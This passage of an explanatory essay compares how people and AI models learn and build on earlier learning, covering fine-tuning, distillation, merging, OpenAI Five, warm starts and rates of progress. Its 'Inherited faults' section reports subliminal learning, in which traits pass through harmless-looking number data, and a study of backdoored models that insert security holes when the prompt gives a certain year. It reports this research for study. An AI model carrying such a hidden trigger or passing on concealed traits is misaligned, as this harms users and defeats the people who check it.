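Part of the early gap probably came from the way the games look. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of them with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer used fewer steps than the model. The text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

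Models may have had relevant practice, too. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the standard colour numbering of the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it, which is evidence that it had practised on them. Developers could also have trained later models on large numbers of games resembling the new ones. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It used an open model and one graphics card, with no internet access. The system tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. It learned by experiment, much as a person with a notebook would, although the human testers did not have one.

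The models take few actions but use a lot of computing. The GPT-6 Astra run that beat the human baseline on 96% of levels cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, so the same money would have bought about 150 sessions before bonuses. A tester's brain uses 30 watt-hours during one session.

The best models, then, can now learn a new game with fixed rules from no more experience than people need. People's remaining advantage is that they need less language to become good learners. GPT-6 Astra can work out a strange game in a few dozen moves, but only after training on a vast amount of data, and nobody has produced that ability from the 100 million words that are enough for a child. ARC Prize also points out that its games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the situations people have to learn in.

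### What other people found out

People could never have discovered much of what they know on their own, however well they learn. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside an Australian creek while eating large amounts of nardoo, a fern. The local Yandruwandha people ate the same plant, but prepared it in ways that probably removed most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. A starving man would not have had time to work out this preparation by trial and error.

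Anthropologists call this kind of inheritance cumulative culture. Each generation learns what earlier ones found and adds a little, until people know more than anyone could invent in a lifetime. Other animals copy one another but seem to accumulate very little. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children had copied others and been taught by them, but the chimpanzees and capuchins did not teach one another.

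Culture partly explains why people learn from less data than machines. A child who hears that certain berries are poisonous learns from other people's experiments without repeating them. A language model also benefits from other people's experiments, since it learns almost entirely from what people have written, but it and the child differ in how much they can take in.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about ten bits a second. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the same rate applies to speech, solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

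This estimate covers what people do deliberately and leaves out the continuous control of muscles and balance. It may also be low for language. A 2019 study of 17 languages put speech at about 39 bits a second, mainly because it took less account of how context makes speech predictable. But the 20 million bits a second from the eyes are still about 500,000 times that rate and two million times the original estimate.

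At ten bits a second, teaching is slow. Pupils in rich countries typically spend about 7,600 hours in compulsory primary and lower secondary lessons, which is enough time for

7,600 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 bits = 274 million bits,

or 34 megabytes. At 39 bits a second it would be about 130. The weights of Qwen 3 32B fill 64 gigabytes and would take 1,600 years to pass on at the lower rate, while a computer can copy them in minutes. The comparison flatters the model a little, since weights are a bulky way of storing knowledge and a pupil already has a brain that can fill in a lot from a few words.

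Each person has to do this learning again from the beginning. Someone who read at 240 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through 1.7 billion words in 40 years, less than a ten-thousandth of Qwen 3's training text. People cope by specializing, which lets a society know far more than any of its members, but specialists need time to find and consult one another. The amount each person has to learn also grows as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones found in US patent records from the late twentieth century that the age at which inventors obtained their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, and that inventors were working in larger teams and narrower fields.

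## How does software start from what earlier versions learned?

Developers of a new program can avoid training it from scratch by starting from a file that holds what an earlier program learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, gave the standard account of why this works for computers but not for brains.

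A digital computer restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1, so the same weights give the same answers on any machine with enough memory, apart from small rounding differences. If the machine breaks, its owner can load the weights onto another, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal. A person's learning is stored in the strengths of synapses between particular brain cells, and is lost when those cells die. Hinton calls computation that is tied to its hardware in this way mortal, and thinks engineers might choose it because it could use very little power.

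The saving would come from analog hardware, such as the in-memory chips in the third section, which store weights as the conductances of tiny resistors. No two of these chips are exactly alike. Suppose one resistor passes 10% more current than designed. A weight of 0.50 then acts as 0.55, and a network that learned on that chip will have adjusted its other weights to suit. If those weights are copied to a chip whose corresponding resistor passes 10% too little current, the same weight acts as 0.45, and the adjustments are wrong. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a drawback of computing with the hardware's own physics instead of simulating it digitally.

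According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), copying a trained network onto an analog chip lowers its accuracy because the conductances that store its weights miss their intended values. The conductances may also drift afterwards. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works poorly on analog circuits because their irregularities distort the calculation.

But mortality is a matter of degree. A company that trains a network digitally can keep the file, write it onto each new analog chip and recalibrate, so it loses only the calibration when a chip fails. Hinton's description fits completely only when the chip does the learning itself and nobody has a digital original. Learning this way would make little sense for a busy data centre, where keeping the weights in place would save only about 13% of the energy per token by the third section's estimate. It makes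 more sense for a cheap device that serves one person and has little to learn.

### How copies learn together

Digital copies can also pool what they learn while they are still learning it. In training, a computer works out a gradient for each weight, which measures how fast the model's error rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. (Backpropagation is an efficient way of getting all the gradients at once.) If *K* copies start with the same weights and each reads different data, they can all make the same change:

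*w* ← *w* − *η*(1/*K*)Σ*g*ₖ

Here *w* is a weight, *g*ₖ is the gradient that copy *k* found for it, and *η* sets the size of the step.

Suppose three copies share a weight of 0.50, the step size is 0.1, and they compute gradients of 2, −1 and 5. The average is 2, so all three copies change the weight to 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. On its own, the second copy would have raised the weight to 0.60 and the third would have cut it to zero. If each copy processed the same number of examples, the average equals the gradient a single copy would have computed from all the examples, so every copy also benefits from the data that the others processed.

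Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. At its peak, the training used 1,536 chips, each calculating gradients from 1,920 moments of play. The chips averaged these gradients before each update, so every update drew on about 2.9 million moments.

But adding copies brings diminishing returns. Early in training, learning from eight times as many moments per step got the program to a given level of skill only about 2.5 times faster. The copies also need to use recent weights. Learning slowed considerably when the data came from weights about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes in a project that lasted months.

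People share what they learn by talking, at roughly ten bits a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. At ten bits a second, sending them would take

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 1.6 trillion seconds,

or about 50,000 years. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second would take 27 minutes.

The 50,000-year figure measures the size of the file of weights, though, which is larger than the knowledge it holds. Developers can often round 16-bit weights to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss, so the model doesn't need most of the 16 bits. Many different sets of weights also produce identical behaviour, and the bits that distinguish one such set from another carry no information about the world. In experiments with invented biographies, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that language models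 stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold 2 trillion bits, which would still take over 6,000 years to recite, so copying remains far faster than teaching.

### Fine-tuning

The simplest way to build on an existing model is to keep training it. Developers load a checkpoint, choose new data, such as legal documents or solved programming problems, and train as before, usually in smaller steps to preserve most of what the model has learned. Then they test the result on both new and old tasks and save it as a new checkpoint. This is called fine-tuning when the added training is short compared with the original.

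Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a small addition instead. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the most common version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, *W*₀. LoRA leaves the grid alone and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

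The rank *r* is the width of the thin grids, and *α* scales the addition. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A company can therefore keep one copy of the large model and a separate small file for each customer or task.

### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an old one (the teacher). The student doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in size and design. In the two common forms of distillation, the student either trains on text the teacher has written or learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible continuation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) uses both.

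A teacher model's probabilities carry more information than a single answer. When asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 1%. A student model trained on one written answer learns only "Canberra", while one trained to match the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than most other words. However, developers need access to those probabilities, whereas anyone who can use the teacher can collect its text.

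Distillation is the closest that software comes to human teaching. Hinton notes that it is also the only way to get knowledge out of a mortal computer. A younger analog machine would have to mimic the older one's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". For digital models, distillation works well enough to be routine, and the student model from Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, kept most of its teachers' improvement.

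### Making a trained network bigger

A larger model has more weights than the old one. Setting the extra weights to random numbers would disrupt the network's outputs, and it would have to relearn some of what it had learned. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced a way to enlarge a network without changing its outputs.

To widen a layer, they duplicate some of its units. Take a unit with two inputs, which it multiplies by 3 and 1. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the unit puts out 5. The next layer multiplies that by 4, so the unit contributes 20. Widening then takes three steps:

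1. Add a second unit with the same incoming weights, 3 and 1. It also puts out 5.
2. Halve the outgoing weight of each twin, from 4 to 2. Each now contributes 10, and the total is still 20.
3. Add a little random noise to one twin's weights. Otherwise the two could receive identical adjustments for ever and never learn different things.

Researchers can deepen a network by inserting a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. This works for rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone, because doing that twice has the same effect as doing it once. Some other units distort every signal, so a new layer of them can't start this way.

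Chen and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognizes images. They trained a smaller version, with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, and then widened it to full size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as one that started from random weights, but in less time.

### Merging

Developers can also combine separately fine-tuned copies of a model. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.56 in a copy fine-tuned on law and 0.47 in a copy fine-tuned on medicine. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. Doing this for every weight can produce one model with some of both skills, without further training. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model with different settings and averaged their weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best individual copy.

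Networks can generally be merged only if they share a common ancestor. A tiny network with two hidden units can reproduce its input. One unit passes on positive inputs, the other outputs the size of negative ones, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The weights into the two units are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out.

Swapping the two units makes the weights −1 and 1 on both sides, but the network still does exactly the same thing. Averaging the two versions weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for any input. Similarly, skills end up in different places in networks that start from different random weights. In copies of one original, they mostly stay in the same places, as long as the copies haven't been trained separately for too long.

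### Ten months of surgery

OpenAI Five shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of starting from what earlier versions learned, because its developers later trained a second program from scratch for comparison. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The program made roughly 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes. It had about 159 million weights and learned by playing against itself, with 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

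Training began on 30 June 2018, long before the design was finished. Berner and colleagues changed how they rewarded the program and what it could observe. They started with a simplified game and added more of the rules over time. The game's publisher, Valve, also kept releasing new versions, and the team switched to one of them only eight days before the most important match.

Starting again after each change would have been safe but far too slow, so the team developed techniques they called surgery. They aimed to build a new network that would choose the same actions as the old one in every situation, even if it had more inputs or larger layers, and then continue training from there. Where an exact match was possible, they used methods similar to Net2Net. Otherwise they accepted an approximate match. They carried out over twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed.

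On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. It then played 7,257 games against the public and lost 42, although people quit 3,140 of the games it won. The contest was also limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

Afterwards the team trained the final design again from random weights, in a run they called Rerun. Berner and colleagues say it took two months, though the dates they list are less than four weeks apart. The table also includes their estimate of how long the project would have taken if they had started training afresh after each of twenty surgeries. Computing is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second for a day.

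| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Twenty fresh starts (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 months | 2 months | 40 months |
| Petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 | 3,000 |
| FLOPs | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five | |

Inheritance saved a great deal of time and computing while the design was still changing. Twenty fresh starts would have taken four times as long and used about four times as much computing, if each had needed as much as Rerun. The team concedes that in practice they would have made fewer changes. But that would have been a drawback too, and surgery always gave them a strong player on which to test the next idea.

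Once the design had settled, training from scratch was clearly better. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and became a much stronger player. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Some of OpenAI Five's computing went to experiments and mistakes that Rerun could skip, so inherited weights weren't the only reason it used more. The inherited weights may well have been one reason it levelled off, since both programs ended with the same design.

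Rerun inherited the code, rewards and training settings that people had worked out over the previous ten months by testing them on OpenAI Five. Including OpenAI Five's training, the whole route to Rerun took 920 petaflop/s-days. Developers can pass on what they have learned through a model's weights or its design, and Rerun is good evidence that the design can be worth more.

### Which current models inherit their weights?

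Google's recent models include both kinds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". A successor came out three months later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes this newer model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro".

The successor, which came from three months of work on an existing model, improved very unevenly. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, the score rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. On a set of long professional tasks, it rose from 18.4% to 33.5%. On a standard test of repairing software, it rose from 76.2% to 80.6%, and on questions about images it fell from 81.0% to 80.5%.

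Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes every later member, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, as based on Gemini 3 Pro. The model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dates from May 2026. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published the details of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about space, and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash as its base. The robotics model is therefore at least two steps removed from Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old.

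Google doesn't explain, though, whether "based on" means further training, distillation or something else. Google's matching summary for Gemma 4, its family of open models, uses the same wording for later members of the family and also lists a version with 12 billion weights. Yet the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes that version as trained from scratch. A developer might reasonably call a model "based on" another when the two share only data and methods.

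Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification" of an earlier model, but it still inherited some of what other AI systems had learned. Its training data included text those systems had generated, and learning from another model's text is a form of distillation.

Google hasn't published how much energy either kind of model took to train, so the best evidence of the saving still comes from the Swiss model Apertus. The additional energy used for version 1.5 was about a fifth of what version 1.0 used. The total for version 1.5, including the training of version 1.0, is about 6.1 gigawatt-hours, a little more than for version 1.0 alone.

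### When a warm start ends up worse

Starting a new round of training from existing weights is called a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that neural networks often do worse with a warm start than when trained from random weights. For simple statistical models, a warm start is usually at least as good.

One network learned to recognize small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10, training on half the training pictures at first and then on all of them. A second network trained on all the pictures from the start. Both learned to classify the training pictures perfectly, but on new pictures the first, warm-started network was right 74.4% of the time and the second 78.0%. On a harder collection with 100 categories, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%.

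A few passes through the first half of the pictures were enough to make the warm-started network perform worse than a fresh one. Some settings closed the gap, but with them the warm-started network took about as long to train as a fresh one. These settings seemed to work by erasing what the network had learned in its first round of training, since its final weights bore little relation to its starting weights.

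Part of the trouble may be that pictures the network has never seen produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, so the new half dominates the changes. Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round, they multiply every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little noise:

*w* ← *λw* + noise

When *λ* is 0.6, a weight of 0.50 becomes about 0.30. Shrinking the weights makes the network's predictions less confident but mostly preserves which answer it ranks first. The network then learned nearly as well as one trained from scratch, and faster.

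These results come from small networks trained on pictures, and Ash and Adams left out standard techniques, such as training on flipped and cropped copies of each picture, that might have changed the size of the gap. They say their finding is consistent with the usual benefit of fine-tuning, which is greatest when a broadly trained model has to learn from little data. A hospital with a thousand scans should still start with a trained model. The result matters more to a company with enough data to train a good model from scratch.

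### Networks that stop learning

Many rounds of training can do more damage than one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a far simpler linear network, or worse.

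The networks had lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first, its earlier learning made it more accurate than a network that was retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 kinds, that learning hindered it, and by 100 it was 5% less accurate than the retrained network.

A simulated robot shaped like an ant fared worst. Its task, walking forwards, never changed. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Most units in its network had gone dormant, meaning they rarely responded to anything and so had little influence on its behaviour.

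Dohare and colleagues largely prevented this loss by resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights at every step. Shrink and perturb also helped, as did penalizing large weights. Developers therefore need to use methods like these to guard against the loss.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues didn't test any, because the experiments would have cost too much. A family of commercial models may also go through only a few rounds of training, rather than thousands. OpenAI Five's early levelling off looks like a loss of plasticity, but nobody has shown that it was.

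### Forgetting

A network can also learn a new task well but lose its ability to do an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current data, including weights that the earlier task relied on.

Suppose a single weight *w* serves two tasks. The error is (*w* − 2)² on the old task and (*w* + 1)² on the new one, so the best value of *w* is 2 for the old task and −1 for the new one. If the model trains only on the new task, *w* moves from 2 to −1, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 9. Training on both together leaves *w* at 0.5, with an error of 2.25 on each. A larger network can often do better than this by using different weights for different tasks, but only if training continues on examples of both.

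Developers therefore mix old data in with the new, or freeze the original weights and train added ones with LoRA. They can also keep the old checkpoint and return to it if an update makes the model worse at chemistry, for example. People have no such backup, so someone who has forgotten their school chemistry has to study it again.

### When old weights don't fit

A new model can't always reuse an old model's weights. A model turns text into numbered tokens, and if its successor divides words up differently, token 5,000 may be "house" in one and "-ing" in the other. The weights attached to that number are then useless without some kind of translation. Net2Net can add only certain kinds of units and layers, and it can't turn one type of network into another.

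Google trained the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 from scratch, for example. Other models in its family pass pictures and sound through separate networks, called encoders, before the language model receives them. This one has no encoders and takes in raw sound and patches of images directly. Gemini 3 Pro was also a new start, and Google DeepMind attributes its improvement over earlier families partly to changes in its architecture.

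In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the outputs of an earlier one (the teacher), so it doesn't need the teacher's weights. This takes more computation than copying the weights, because the teacher has to generate millions of examples and the student has to train on them. The student also may not learn everything the teacher could do.

This suggests that it is sensible for developers to reuse weights within a model family, while the design stays much the same, and to start again when they have a better design or the old weights have become a burden. Google seems to follow this pattern. Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers still most commonly took in substantial new data by discarding the old network and training a new one. The Gemini 3 family shows that a company can now release several generations before starting again.

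### Inherited faults

Reusing a model's weights passes on its mistakes as readily as its skills. A model fine-tuned from one that is poor at Welsh will probably be poor at Welsh too, and Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the known limitations of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Faults like these are easy to look for, but in 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered one that is much harder to detect, which they named subliminal learning.

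Researchers told a language model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs made up entirely of numbers, fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them, and asked that copy to name its favourite animal. It named owls far more often than before. A model trained to behave badly could also pass on some of its bad behaviour through numbers that looked harmless.

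The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The likely reason is the same as for merging. In copies of one model, the weights that produce number lists overlap in the same way with the weights that produce opinions about animals, so imitating a teacher's slightly unusual numbers also shifts the student's opinions. A model with a different origin uses different weights to produce the same numbers. Developers very often train a model on the outputs of a closely related one, so the need for a shared base gives them little protection.

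Later studies found that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5 7B, which named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. Fine-tuning it on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves raised this to as much as 50.4%, but only when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without them, the rate was about 13%. The effect was weak when the LoRA addition was very small or very large, and it vanished when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. They conclude that it is a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion may not apply to the original results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

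A student can also pick up a different quirk from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong tested models with 30 favourite colours, cities and animals. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite did. A teacher whose favourite was emerald could make its student favour green. A developer who checks only for the teacher's exact quirk could miss the one the student picked up. Zhao and Zhong, like Cloud and colleagues with their open models, used small LoRA additions, so their results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues.

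Faults in the weights themselves seem to pass more reliably to later versions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This hidden behaviour persisted after the usual safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Anyone who built on such a model without knowing its history could inherit the flaw and fail to train it out.

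Copying can also give thousands of machines the same fault at once. Two accountants trained at different schools will make different mistakes, so one has a fair chance of catching the other's, whereas a second copy of a model is likely to repeat the first one's error. But once developers have found a fault and corrected the weights, they can replace every copy they control within hours, which is faster than anyone could correct a bad habit across a whole profession.

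## How much faster does software improve than people do, and what slows it?

A developer who has corrected a model can replace every copy within hours, but producing a better model takes months. People improve in three ways, at very different speeds. Natural selection changes their genes over many generations, each person learns over a lifetime, and societies accumulate better methods and tools.

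### Genes

Natural selection adds information to a species when some variants leave more descendants than others. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two parents with 16 children. If the population stays level, only two of the 16 reproduce. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits in that generation. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, puts the general limit at about

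log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation,

where *N* is the number of offspring per pair. Four children allow 1 bit. At today's world average of about 2.2, the limit is under 0.2.

The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his 1999 model, as Worden describes it, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies.

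With mutation alone, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation, because children are near copies of a parent and, once most positions are good, a random change is more likely to spoil one than fix it. When parents mix their genes, a child can inherit good positions from both, so the children vary widely without being worse on average.

Suppose *G* is 100 million and half the positions are good. The number of good positions then has a standard deviation of ½√*G*, or 5,000. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 good positions. MacKay found that the gain is of the order of √*G* bits, or 10,000 here. The table converts these limits to years, at 25 years per generation.

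| Model | Bits per generation | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation alone | 1 | 0.04 |
| Sexual reproduction, *G* = 100 million (Worden's figure for people) | 10,000 | 400 |
| Sexual reproduction, *G* = 6.2 billion (the whole human genome) | 79,000 | 3,100 |

The higher rates can't last. A species gaining 10,000 bits per generation would have all 100 million positions correct after about 10,000 generations, or 250,000 years, and would then gain nothing more until its surroundings changed.

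Worden thinks MacKay's model is irrelevant to any real species because fitness isn't a sum of separate contributions from each position in the genome. If one enzyme in a chain of reactions fails, the whole chain fails, however good the others are. Worden also argues that only the bits that show in an animal's body or behaviour matter, and that these increase by only about one per generation, with or without sex. At that rate, the two million years in which the human brain grew so much would have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

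The objection is strong for new organs but weaker for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of genetic variants with small effects. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each position, and they note that studies of whole genomes commonly find traits built this way. They also proved that the gain per generation is at most

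*kNC*,

where *N* is now the size of the population, *C* measures how much fitness varies within it, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In a large population this allows far more than one bit. But it limits the information in the make-up of the whole population, and a typical genome may hold much less. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, likewise finds that sexual evolution can carry much more information than asexual evolution, provided that the genetic code spreads each trait over many positions.

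Whoever is right, ten years is less than half a generation, which is too short for selection to noticeably change how well people do office work.

Bit counts allow only a rough comparison between these limits and the speed of training, because the bits do different things. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the language model Qwen 3 32B could hold 64 billion bits of facts. Selection at 400 bits per year would need 160 million years to supply as many. But a bit in the genome might change a rule that the growing brain applies to millions of connections, whereas one in Qwen might be part of somebody's birthday.

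Natural selection and training also differ in their feedback. An animal's whole life contributes one result to selection, the number of its offspring, while training computes a separate gradient for every weight from every batch of text. Genetic change is more like a change to a model's design than a training update. An update that changes 32 billion weights doesn't add 32 billion bits of knowledge, because most of the changes are tiny and many cancel out later. Biologists haven't agreed on how to measure the information gained through evolution. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes another measure, based on what an organism reveals about its environment.

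### Learning and culture

People learn far faster during their lives than their species evolves. At Zheng and Meister's rate of ten bits a second, a person can take in 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. At one bit per generation, selection would need seven million years to add as many, although the two figures count different kinds of information.

However, learning on the job doesn't make a workforce steadily better. If people retire and newcomers replace them at a constant rate, the average worker will have no more experience in ten years than today. Individuals also often stop improving. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of doctors, and in 32 of them performance declined with years in practice on every measure.

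Lasting improvement comes mostly from culture, since each generation starts with the methods and tools of the one before. Output per hour of work in US businesses has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, which doubles it in 35 years. Much of that growth comes from machines rather than from more skilful people. A new tool can also raise output suddenly. In the study of professional tasks described in the fourth section, experts who used Claude took 23% less time, so they did about 30% more per hour, a gain that would take 13 years at the usual rate.

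### The cost of a fixed result

The simplest way to measure progress in software is to hold the result constant and see how fast the computing needed to reach it falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, did this for training. They collected over 200 results on two standard tests of predicting text, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula relating how well a model predicts to its size, training data and year. The computing needed to train an equally good model halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, that is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

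Researchers dispute what caused the fall. Over the whole period, Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing the main inventions from small models one at a time. These inventions accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

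Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer that language models use today. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, from modest in small models to enormous in large ones. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 6,930. On this account, algorithms did improve, but much of the benefit appeared only because companies were also buying many more chips. If spending on chips stopped growing, measured progress in algorithms would probably slow too.

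The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen faster than the computing needed to train one. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared what developers charged for models that reached a given score on six tests. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent, so they might not continue.

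A model with cheap tokens may write many more of them, so Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole test, which fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, where competition leaves little room for profit, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The cost still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms.

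| What falls, for the same result | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Computing to train a model | 2.8-fold |
| Price per token of using a model | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Cost of running a whole test | 5- to 10-fold |
| The part of that cost due to algorithms | about 3-fold |
| Energy per AI task (IEA) | 10-fold or more |
| Energy per operation on a chip | 1.3-fold |

The last row comes from the third section, where chip efficiency doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, more efficient chips explain little of the IEA's tenfold fall in energy. Most of it must come from smaller models, skipping unneeded weights, coarser numbers and fuller batches. Similarly, Elsworth and colleagues attributed a factor of 23 in the 33-fold fall in energy for a median Gemini prompt to improvements in the models, and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Google didn't hold the prompts constant, though, so that fall may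 partly reflect changes in what people asked.

GLM 5.2 used about 3.2 times as much energy per successful task as an expert's brain (see the fourth section). If that energy fell tenfold each year, a model of the same ability would match the brain's energy use in six months. If it fell threefold each year, that would take about a year.

But buyers of the best model don't get these savings at first. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of its previous flagship. The savings came with Fable 5's successor, Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run and better at many tasks.

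### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Progress looks different when measured by what the best software can do, regardless of cost. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals had already been paid to complete the projects, which took them a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

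Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name succeeded on 41.3% of the projects in November 2026, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Probably no profession has improved so much in 13 months, although the other 59% of the projects would still need a person. The index doesn't measure energy use, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model is more energy-efficient.

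The research organization METR measures AI progress by how long a task would take a person if an AI can complete it in half of its attempts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. That is at least 240 times as long, or about eight doublings in 25 months.

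Succeeding half the time is a low standard for many jobs, so these lengths overstate the work an employer could hand over unchecked. How the lengths change over time is more informative than the lengths themselves.

### AI's share of AI research

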